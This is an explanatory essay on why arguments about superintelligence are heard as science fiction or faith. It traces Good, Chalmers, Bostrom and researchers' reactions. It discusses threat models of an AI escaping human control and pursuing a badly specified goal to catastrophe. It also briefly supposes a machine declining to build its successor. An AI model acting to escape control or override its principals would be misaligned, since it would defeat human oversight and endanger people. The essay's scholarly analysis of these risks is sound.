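# Why Arguments About Superintelligence Are Heard as Science Fiction or Religion

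## What is superintelligence, and what does it mean to read it as fiction or faith?

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). Bostrom counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields, so a program that only beats everyone at chess does not qualify. He left open whether a superintelligence would have conscious experiences and whether it would run on a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no single person could, but they do not qualify because neither is an intellect. Bostrom pointed out, for example, that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

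Since the middle of the twentieth century, some mathematicians and philosophers have argued that people could build a superintelligence and that this could end in disaster. Many AI researchers, commentators and members of the public hear this argument as a film plot or a prophecy. It has long been associated with science fiction. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, by the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Turing supposed that people might stay in control by switching off the power at strategic moments, but thought that the species would still feel humbled. Wilks's next sentence is about HAL 9000, the malign spaceship computer in the film *2001*.

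Superintelligence was a remote subject for most of the time since Turing spoke, but it no longer is. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that in October 2025 a group including Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. One scientist who signed wrote in Asia Times that what was once science fiction had become "a concrete engineering goal for the coming decade".

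### Good's argument

The core argument about superintelligence comes from a paragraph by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
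2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, so it surpasses every human at designing machines.
3. If humans designed it, then it can design something better than the best they could manage, and that includes something better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer again, and the same reasoning applies to it.

Good made this argument in a single sentence and left out step 3, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) added when he restated the argument in *The Singularity*. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence once machines can design better machines. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quoted the passage but stopped just before that proviso. The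 proviso is important because the danger depends on whether people can control the machine. It is also strange, because Good expected the machine itself to explain how to control it.

The four steps don't explain how anyone would get the first such machine, and Good relied on guesses about cost to fill that gap. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) suggests that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably match a human baby for many times the money, and the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good's 1965 paper answers an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when people can make human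 brains by the usual method. Good agreed that stopping at that level would waste money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build the human-level machine could get an ultraintelligent one for double the price.

Step 2 follows from the definition, and step 3 holds if "better designer" means what it seems to mean. The gap comes after step 4, where Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. The premises imply that each machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how long the work would take. If each gain is half the size of the one before, for example, gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20, and progress levels off. The argument also requires the machine to be willing to do the work. Good recognized that a machine might be unwilling to design its own replacement, and answered that it could still improve itself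 piece by piece by acquiring new equipment.

Good was also less certain than "unquestionably" suggests. In the 1962 essay, he accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for tasks such as retrieving information, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. He guessed 1978 for the date. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine by the end of the century. Both dates were wrong, which counts against Good as a forecaster but not much against the four steps, since they include no dates.

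### The neighbouring terms

"Singularity" is a looser name for the intelligence explosion, and it often comes with hopes of immortality and cosmic change. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress and "our models must be discarded". Chalmers found people using the word in three ways. Some mean any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results. Others use it strictly, for a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. In theory, this could happen if a machine took two years to build a successor that was twice as fast and a little more intelligent. The successor would need one year to do the same, and the next machine six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 4, an infinite number of generations would fit into four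 years. Chalmers noted that the laws of physics forbid this. He kept the third sense, Good's, in which machines design better machines without any need for infinity. "Intelligence explosion" is the safer term for writers who mean only that mechanism.

Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) formally defines it and writes that many members hope to become people who do not age, who control their own moods, and who surpass any human genius by as much as humans surpass other primates. He also warns that some of these technologies could threaten the survival of the species, and includes preventing this in the movement's agenda.

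One of the hoped-for technologies is mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer. A machine might scan the connections between a brain's neurons and run the same computations in electronics, or surgeons might replace the neurons one at a time until none of the originals remained. An upload would not age, and it could keep back-up copies. Bostrom reported that many philosophers think an upload would be the same person under at least some conditions, and then asked who would own the property and be married to the spouse if there were several copies of one mind. Uploading comes up in discussions of superintelligence partly because people worry about whether humans could keep up with machines. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thought that humans who wanted to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems would probably have to give up their biological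 core entirely.

The last term, existential risk, means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* excludes catastrophes from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade. Bostrom called such catastrophes "endurable", but added that this does not make them acceptable.

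### Three claims that people run together

People often treat three separate claims about superintelligence as one. The possibility claim is that people can build it. The danger claim is that, if built, it would put humanity at grave risk. The paradise claim is that it would bring immortality, or something close to heaven on earth. The last two claims are conditional, so a person can accept either while doubting that superintelligence will ever exist, much as one can think a meeting with aliens would go badly without expecting it to happen.

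Good accepted the possibility claim and left the other two open. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain", and suggested one "megakeynes", a million times the value of Keynes. He thought the machine would give humans a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or might make them redundant.

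To conclude that superintelligence would be dangerous, and not just possible, one must also assume that it does not imply benevolence, as the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) noted in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Philosophers in the tradition of Kant have denied something like this, holding that a more rational being would understand morality better and act on it better. Someone who agrees with them can expect superintelligence without fearing it. Vinge complained that Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not followed up its most disturbing consequences, and argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the danger comes from indifference, because humans need scarce resources to live and AIs may have other uses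 for those resources. This argument involves no promise of paradise, and people can take the danger seriously without being confident that superintelligence is coming. Müller, who has doubts about the whole line of thought, still judged that a risk of this size deserves discussion even from people who think it very improbable, because they could be wrong.

The hope of escaping death does not depend on superintelligence. In 2003, according to Bostrom, "many but not all" transhumanists expected superintelligence in the first half of the century. The FAQ's plans for longer life include gene therapy and stem cells, neither of which requires it.

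The claims are therefore logically separate, but their proponents overlap. Müller observed that those who stress the benefits (the inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example) and those who stress the risks (Bostrom, for example) tend to sympathise with the idea of humans surviving in another physical form, such as an upload. Bostrom wrote both the transhumanist FAQ and the definition of existential risk. Within a few paragraphs, Vinge considered both the physical extinction of the human race and a universe "filled with benevolent gods", and admitted that he wanted to become one of them. So a listener who detects a longing for immortality among people who make the argument is not imagining it. But attacking one claim does not refute another, and a proof that uploading is impossible would not affect Good's four steps.

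### The dismissive and the devotional reading

The dismissive reading sets the argument aside because it takes it for a story or a faith. *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015), an essay on the website of the Boston public broadcaster GBH, states that "The singularity is science fiction." It also calls the singularity an artificial problem, on the grounds that nobody had yet made systems "even a little bit intelligent". That second claim is an ordinary factual objection, which anyone can check in a way they can't check the label, and it has held up poorly since. A critic who rejects Good's argument because the gains might shrink from one generation to the next is not giving a dismissive reading, even if the critic also jokes about Hollywood.

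The devotional reading takes the argument as a prophecy or promise that gives life a purpose. The novelist David Brin (1998) came near this reading in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, where he imagined his readers' grandchildren "living almost like gods, with omniscient knowledge and perception, and near immortality". Brin allowed that those descendants might find such musings amusing and naive, but a true devotee would drop that reservation and arrange a life around the coming event. Devotees and scoffers can agree entirely about what kind of thing the argument is, and neither needs to ask whether each step follows from the one before.

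Researchers' views differ both between and within groups, which include at least academic AI scientists, the staff of the laboratories that build the systems, and safety researchers, who study how such systems might go wrong. Vinge described a 1992 workshop, held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist in something other than biological tissue, but they disagreed widely about hardware. One minority thought that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while another suspected that they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Safety researchers have also used the label "science fiction" themselves. The Singularity Institute applied it to the idea of a robot rebellion, in which machines come to resent their low status, and described its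 own interest as "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". Two researchers who both say "that is science fiction" may therefore be talking about different things, one about Good's argument and the other about the film version of it.

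## How did philosophers separate the argument from fiction and faith?

Chalmers began thinking about the intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in an AI laboratory at Indiana University. When he wrote about it in 2010, few other academics had done so. Good's paper had made little impression in 1965, and the discussion had since moved to internet forums, popular books and workshops organised by the Singularity Institute. Chalmers suspected that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" had put academics off, and he called their resistance "a shame".

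His main reason was practical, since an intelligence explosion could cure every known disease or end the human race, and even a small chance of one deserves some thought. He also found the idea philosophically interesting because it raises the questions of what intelligence is, how it relates to values, and whether a person could survive a move into a computer. He admitted that his discussion would be speculative, but thought one could speculate with "at least a modicum of rigor" by writing the argument out as premises and a conclusion. An opponent then has to say which premise is false, and everyone can see what else the opponent must accept by denying it.

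### Three premises and a qualification

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

His argument runs as follows:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI (the equivalence premise).
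2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters (the extension premise).
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters (the amplification premise).
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Earlier advocates had expected faster progress. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and in 1996 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, but later dropped that estimate. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. He thought software was the bottleneck, which makes charts of rising computer speed a poor guide to the date.

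He gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

Several philosophers and scientists had already denied that a computer could match a human mind. Roger Penrose held that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers answers that the argument doesn't require AI to be an ordinary computer, and that engineers could exploit the same quantum processes. John Searle held that even a perfect simulation of a brain might lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent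 outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. A third objection is that the brain is not a mechanical system at all. Chalmers thinks the evidence is against this view, but he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled. He also concedes that every route to AI had proved harder than its pioneers expected.

The extension premise depends on the method people use to create AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He points out that biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain simulation isn't clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, since people can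 usually improve a program or a learning algorithm soon after they have one that works.

Chalmers's amplification premise restates Good's argument and specifies the size of each gain, which Good left out. Chalmers calls the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator δ, and assumes that every later machine exceeds its own creator by at least δ. Enough gains of at least that size will add up to any level of intelligence, so the series eventually reaches AI++. The assumption depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

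Chalmers called this the most crucial assumption in the argument and listed the ways it could fail. There might be a ceiling on intelligence, returns might diminish, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. His evidence for it is thin. He observes that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average human made the difference between "a computer and nothing of importance", but this is one case, and Turing did not work alone. His fallback is that a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

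Chalmers predicts that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", and he defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a worldwide ban, or a machine declining to build its successor would count. A ceiling on intelligence would not, because then the capacity would not exist and one of his premises would be false. The qualifier therefore doesn't make his prediction true by definition. He admits that some cases are unclear, such as a shortage of resources, which could either prevent systems from using the capacity or mean that they lack it.

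The qualification turns a forecast into a conditional claim that there will be superintelligence within centuries if nothing stops people and machines from using their abilities. Critics can challenge specific points by denying that any ability amplifies itself in the way the argument requires, denying that such an ability would bring along the other abilities people care about, or predicting a defeater, something that would stop people or machines from using their abilities. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines would choose not to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would probably not prevent the research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

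So someone can accept every premise and still expect that superintelligence will never arrive, which would be odd if the argument were a prophecy. But this caution also makes the conclusion harder to refute. Because the argument allows for centuries of development and for defeaters, events within one lifetime are unlikely to disprove it, and critics have to challenge the premises instead.

### Pigliucci's complaint and Chalmers's replies

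The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York in 2009 and thought it was very bad. He complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, gave no positive reasons for the premises, and left the audience to disprove them. He also thought that the qualifier "absent defeaters" emptied the argument of content, and that Chalmers was extrapolating from growth in computing power. These are ordinary objections, but Pigliucci was also dismissive. He said that Chalmers read too much science fiction, and ended by recommending the television series *Battlestar Galactica* as a more entertaining source of the same ideas.

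Chalmers answers most of these complaints in the published paper. He gives the definitions, a separate argument for each premise and the narrow account of defeaters, and he rejects extrapolation from hardware. But he only half answers the complaint about definitions. All three levels depend on one system being "more intelligent" than another, and the comparison with a mouse illustrates the difference without measuring it. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal symposium on the paper, Awret (2012) compared the gap between AI++ and humans to the gap between humans and ants, and it is hard to tell whether that is a different claim.

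Chalmers himself pointed out this weakness. If the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one, so he restricted it to scales that fit people's intuitive judgements. He also offered a version that replaces intelligence with an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. Suppose people can build a system with δ times their own programming ability, where δ is now a ratio greater than 1, and each gain in ability brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to build good programmers. After *n* generations, programming ability will have grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. If δ is 1.1, for example, a hundredfold increase takes at most 49 generations.

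This version avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but runaway improvement in programming ability matters only if other abilities improve with it. Chalmers found that more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and he called the general question open.

The symposium drew 26 commentaries, and Chalmers replied to them in 2012. By his count, about fifteen endorsed the idea or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were firmly sceptical. This count is weak evidence of academic opinion, since the editor had invited many of the contributors, but it is more useful as a test of Chalmers's method. He had hoped to force sceptics to name the premise they rejected, and he judged the attempt "partially successful". Three of the seven firm sceptics engaged with the premises in detail, and the other four mostly did not.

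Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definition of δ, which rules out ever-smaller improvements. Chalmers was right about the formal point, but one can still doubt whether each machine could beat its creator by δ, and Chalmers agreed that people can question that.

The economist Robin Hanson made the opposite complaint, that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. IQ scores were already rising by three points a decade and culture was developing too, so Hanson expected these trends to produce AI++ levels of intelligence anyway. Chalmers calculated that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might count as AI+ but is far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human.

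Three of the firm sceptics thought that AI would leave out something essential to human intelligence. Susan Greenfield said it was understanding, Francis Heylighen a body and Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers answered that builders could give a machine a body and a society, and that the argument works equally well with "understanding" in place of "intelligence". The second reply is a little hasty, because it requires that a machine with better understanding could build a machine with better understanding still. This is the proportionality thesis again, and it is no easier to establish for understanding than for intelligence.

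Others thought the subject was a distraction. McDermott said environmental catastrophe and nuclear war mattered more, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said the same of society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which leaves thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment.

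### Bostrom's disclaimers

Chalmers kept the word "singularity" and narrowed its meaning, but Bostrom dropped it in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that people had used it in too many senses and that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". (Millenarians expect a coming age of perfection.) Most of these senses and connotations were irrelevant to his argument, so he wrote about an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence instead. Much like Chalmers, he stated his premises explicitly, expressed degrees of belief, set no date, and described a danger that requires no malice.

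Bostrom also said that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously did not need the growth curves that often accompany talk of the singularity. He reported Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of that size would have it doubling about every two weeks.

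Nick Bostrom noted that since the 1940s the expected arrival of human-level machines had receded "at a rate of one year per year". He suggested that forecasters favor twenty years because it is close enough to attract attention and far enough away to leave room for breakthroughs, and because their careers may be over before they can be proved wrong. He reported surveys in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and 90% by 2075, but he thought the experts had put too little probability on later dates. He also thought it more likely than they did that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level machines, and he expected the result to be extremely good or extremely bad rather than something in between.

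The book's best-known disclaimer is in the preface, which a blogger reproduced in *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016). "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong," Bostrom writes, and an endnote adds that he doesn't know which ones. But he doesn't retract his argument. He says the disclaimer is not false modesty, because he believes the alternatives are substantially worse, including the default view that people can ignore superintelligence for now.

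*The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of Bostrom (November 2015), reports that Bostrom dislikes science fiction and has never been keen on stories that "just try to present 'wow' ideas". Bostrom cared whether there was a good reason to change one's degree of belief, and years earlier he had warned of a "good-story bias" in how people judge scenarios. He told Khatchadourian that the field had traditionally been occupied by cranks, popular media and retired physicists who could no longer do serious work. Academics stayed away, he said, because they did not want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot type of things". Chalmers gave a similar explanation, but he blamed the flavour of the idea rather than the people associated with it.

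In an interview with Andy Fitch, *Letter from Utopia: Talking to Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom said that theologians, novelists and people in pubs often talk about the future to say something about the present, but that he was interested in the future "in its own right". When Fitch asked about omniscience, Bostrom answered that a superintelligence would know many more things than people do, but its knowledge would still be partial, and that omnipotence was a concept for theology.

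Films about dangerous machines usually need a villain, but Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments don't have one. According to Awret, Chalmers was inclined to think that a system's values are largely independent of its intelligence, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. Bostrom made a similar point to Fitch, saying that "empathy" can mean either knowing what other people feel or caring about it. Psychopaths often have the first without the second, and he expected the same of an advanced AI unless its designers took special care. The bad outcome he described was a universe full of paperclips, or something equally worthless, produced by a machine pursuing a goal that people had specified badly. A review published by IEET, a technology think tank, called Bostrom's machine "maniacal" but noted that it does not fit the stereotype of robots in deliberate revolt.

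One of Bostrom's examples is the stock market crash of May 6, 2010. A large seller had started a program to sell futures contracts. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, on the usually sound assumption that high volume means plenty of buyers. That afternoon, much of the volume came from other programs passing the same contracts back and forth. Prices collapsed, and for a while the market was down by a trillion dollars. Bostrom said that these programs were not intelligent and that superintelligence would be a different kind of threat. He used the crash to show that a program can keep following a sensible instruction after the assumption behind it has failed, and that it can do damage without anyone intending harm.

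Bostrom made his most direct statement about religion before the book, in section 5.3 of the *Transhumanist FAQ*. He wrote that transhumanism is not a religion but "might serve a few of the same functions", such as giving people a sense of direction and purpose. He said it differs from religion because transhumanists rely on science, technology and human effort rather than supernatural powers, and because they have no fixed dogmas and want to find out where they are wrong. He conceded that very long life, "unfading bliss" and "godlike intelligence" used to be the concern of religious institutions, and said that transhumanists now discuss them as possible feats of engineering. He therefore separates transhumanism from religion by its methods, but their hopes are much the same, and critics who call belief in the singularity a faith start from that overlap.

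### Did Bostrom keep to his own caution?

Bostrom helped organise the transhumanist movement before he was known for warning about AI. According to Khatchadourian, he joined an online transhumanist group, the Extropians, in 1996, and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association a year later. He paid for membership of Alcor, a company that would freeze his body when he died in the hope of reviving him later, and wore its contact details on an ankle band. He had also written a fable about a kingdom terrorised by an insatiable dragon to argue for ending ageing. A friend from his student days thought his interest in science grew out of an "understandable desire to live forever, basically".

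Bostrom's most exalted publication is probably *Letter from Utopia* (2008), a short piece that appeared in an academic journal alongside papers on traffic deaths and military robots. He writes as a possible future self who begs present-day humans to bring him into existence. "Your body is a deathtrap," he tells them. He urges them to secure life against ageing, expand their minds and raise their well-being. He says that he and his contemporaries "bear witness", and that if present-day humans had any idea of what they lacked, they would be clawing at the padlock "in sacred frenzy". A reader could easily take this for scripture, and some people have used it that way. An abridged version is among the speeches collected for the Secular Solstice, a gathering with songs and readings for people who mostly have no church.

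The letter's future self is also cautious. It offers no blueprint or timetable, declines to advise on theology, says that wishful thinking and incantation won't work, and fears that the pursuit of utopia "will bring out the worst in you". More importantly, the letter makes only the paradise claim. It describes no intelligence explosion and doesn't argue that superintelligence is coming. Bostrom has also distanced himself somewhat from that period. On his website, he notes that about a hundred people worked on the *Transhumanist FAQ* with him and that it feels as if it came from another era.

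*Superintelligence* is harder to excuse in this way, because it contains both the caution and the exaltation. Khatchadourian found it analytical and often lucid, "yet punctuated by moments of messianic urgency". The two mix in Bostrom's calculation of what is at stake. He supposes that a civilisation spreading through the observable universe could perform 10⁸⁵ computations. A simulated human mind might need 10¹⁸ per second, or about 10²⁷ for a hundred years of life, so the total would allow 10⁵⁸ lives. If a single teardrop of joy represented the happiness of each life, he writes, the tears would fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. He adds that it is really important to make sure that they "truly are tears of joy".

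Bostrom's division is correct, and he states his assumptions, including that no aliens have a prior claim on the space. But the image of the oceans adds only feeling to the argument. If the value of preventing a catastrophe depends on 10⁵⁸ happy simulated people, then the urgency of the danger claim comes from the paradise claim. Khatchadourian concluded that, on this kind of arithmetic, Bostrom believed his work "could dwarf the moral importance of anything else".

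Bostrom knew that the promise of a huge reward can mislead people into acting on a tiny chance. He had written a dialogue in which a mugger uses such a promise to persuade the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. Bostrom's warning about extinction does not depend on the huge number of people who might live in the future. Someone who cares only about people alive today has reason enough to worry about extinction, provided that the chance of it is not minute.

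The book's ending raises the same difficulty. Bostrom compares humanity to children playing with a bomb whose blast "would bring down the firmament", and calls reducing existential risk part of "the essential task of our age". Between those two phrases he writes, "This is not a prescription of fanaticism", and adds that the explosion might be many decades away and that people should hold on to their common sense and good humour. He told Fitch that such "attempts at poetic wording" may come from wanting people to look up from the soil in front of them.

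He was generally cautious about what would happen and when, but not when he described what was at stake. In conversation, though, he could be cautious about the stakes too. He told Khatchadourian that nobody was likely to work out a detailed blueprint for utopia, and imagined great apes deciding whether to evolve into humans and listing, as a point in favour, that they could have a lot of bananas.

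Many readers restored the associations Bostrom had tried to remove. Brundage (2015), in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a mostly admiring review, complained that Bostrom's ideas were widely mischaracterized. Pacific Standard's review, *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, brought back the word "singularity", which Bostrom had dropped, and promised readers a "near-inevitable" rise of superintelligence. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) grouped him with Kurzweil and credited Bostrom with making the idea legitimate. Quillette (2024) said that his book had done more than any other to move worries about AI from "silly" to "serious", but it also gave "the singularity" as another name for superintelligence.

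## How have AI researchers received the argument?

The people who reintroduced the associations with science fiction and religion were mostly reviewers and magazine writers. AI researchers are better placed to find a false premise in the argument, so it would count for more if they had also heard it as science fiction or religion. Some did, but many of their remarks that sound like mockery were forecasts that the machines were too far off to worry about.

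### The IEEE Spectrum issue of 2008

In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a large professional society of engineers, published a special issue on the singularity. In his introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the journalist Glenn Zorpette describes "the creed of the singularitarians" and repeats a nickname for the singularity, "the rapture of the geeks". (In some Protestant teaching, the rapture is the moment when Jesus carries the faithful up to heaven.) Zorpette asks why a mere journalist should question the idea that some people now alive will live indefinitely, and answers, "Because we all know it's wrong." The science writer John Horgan, who contributed an article on consciousness, called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision".

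Both men were mainly attacking the paradise claim. Zorpette targeted the version in which people upload their minds and escape death, and he acknowledged that other versions "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff". He conceded much of the possibility claim, calling the brain a very powerful and very odd computer and saying he thought it only a matter of time before someone recreated its functions in a machine. His best argument was that believers conveniently predicted the great event early enough to save them from dying. That is a reason to distrust Kurzweil's dates, but it doesn't apply to someone who expects superintelligence in two hundred years, or who expects it to be lethal.

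The IEEE Spectrum issue is weak evidence about AI researchers, because the religious language came from journalists. The contributor closest to the field was the roboticist Rodney Brooks of MIT. According to IEEE Spectrum, Brooks and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi were confident that consciousness would one day arise in a machine. They were less hopeful about uploading, especially in time to help anyone now living, which is an ordinary disagreement about how hard it is and when it might happen.

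### The Asilomar panel

The field's main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), took up the question in the same year. It had elected Eric Horvitz, a scientist at Microsoft, as its president in 2007. Until then, Khatchadourian writes, it had given almost no attention to the ethical and social implications of its members' research. Horvitz had been friendly with Good, and remembered a creative, funny man who called many of his own ideas P.B.I.s, for "partly baked ideas". Horvitz thought people outside the field were now treating Good's paper "as this Bible" and studying it "with a silver pointer", the instrument readers use to follow the text of a Torah scroll. He investigated the idea anyway, arguing that even if the scenarios were crazy or improbable, it would be useful to find out whether researchers could do something in advance about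 a poor outcome.

AAAI lists 25 panel members, with Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell as co-chairs. After several months of discussion by email and phone, 19 people met on February 21 and 22, 2009, at Asilomar, the Californian conference ground where biologists had discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975. They included leading figures such as Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden. AAAI's description of their task mentions Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity in the same paragraph as Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics and popular movies about machines that escape control. The committee promised to address "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about the long term.

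Horvitz and Selman, the panel's co-chairs, published an interim report in August 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. They attributed the radical views to "futurists and science-fiction authors". That description was partly true of Vinge but left out Good, a statistician.

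They also gave almost no reasons. The report recommends sharing with the public the rationale for scientists' "overall comfort", but doesn't state it. It comes closest when it remarks that AI scientists themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. Khatchadourian lists some of the unresolved questions behind the scepticism. Nobody fully understood what intelligence is, so nobody could say whether it would grow in a machine the way Good imagined. It was also unclear whether better software would be enough without slow learning from experience, and whether a program could rewrite itself fundamentally without breaking. These questions bear directly on Good's argument and on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, but because they were unanswered, they supported uncertainty better than comfort.

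Some panelists felt that they were meeting amid "a perception of urgency by non-experts", for which Horvitz and Selman gave the example of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil's book and a then-forthcoming film. The group suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and redirecting attention to shorter-term challenges. But panelists also wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems would do. Some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly and study how likely its different forms were, which suggests that they didn't regard the idea as only a story.

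David McAllester, who chaired the group on pace and control, was more cautious than the report. He told Khatchadourian that he did not want to say "we are ninety-nine per cent certain that we are safe for fifty years", because that felt like hubris. Selman remembered the general mood as polite interest in something that was "not going to happen". About five years later, in slides titled *Intelligence Explosion: Science or Fiction?*, he reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally starting to work.

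### The dismissals of 2015

In January 2015 the physicist Max Tegmark held a closed meeting in Puerto Rico between AI researchers and people who worried about AI's long-term risks, including Bostrom. Someone advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. The meeting ended peacefully and produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which many prominent researchers signed. But the argument continued in public. Khatchadourian observed that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI.

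Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". He had belonged to the AAAI panel, though he is not among the listed attendees at Asilomar. Another leading researcher, whom Khatchadourian does not name, worried about machine intelligence no more than about "overpopulation on Mars". Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, thought it was ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away".

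Etzioni's reasons for using the label were about timing. He agreed that the field would one day have to face the questions Bostrom raised. He had explored them in a short paper decades earlier, but concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively. He told Khatchadourian that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years, while most computer scientists would see no reason why it shouldn't happen within a million. He accepted that he might be wrong about the rate of progress and asked for evidence. The Mars joke is also about timing. Mars could become overcrowded, but people would have to get there first, and they would have plenty of warning. Someone who makes this joke can accept that superintelligence is possible and would be dangerous, and deny only that anyone needs to act yet.

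The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether there would be a warning. Bostrom thought there might not be. He argued that researchers could work for decades to match a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot, without alarming anyone. But the brains of a village idiot and a scientific genius are almost identical, so the step from one to the other might be short. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, added an example from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read the comment the next day, went for a walk in irritation, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story proves that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about how remote a technology is, but not that AI researchers were wrong, since many promised technologies, including several in AI, never arrived.

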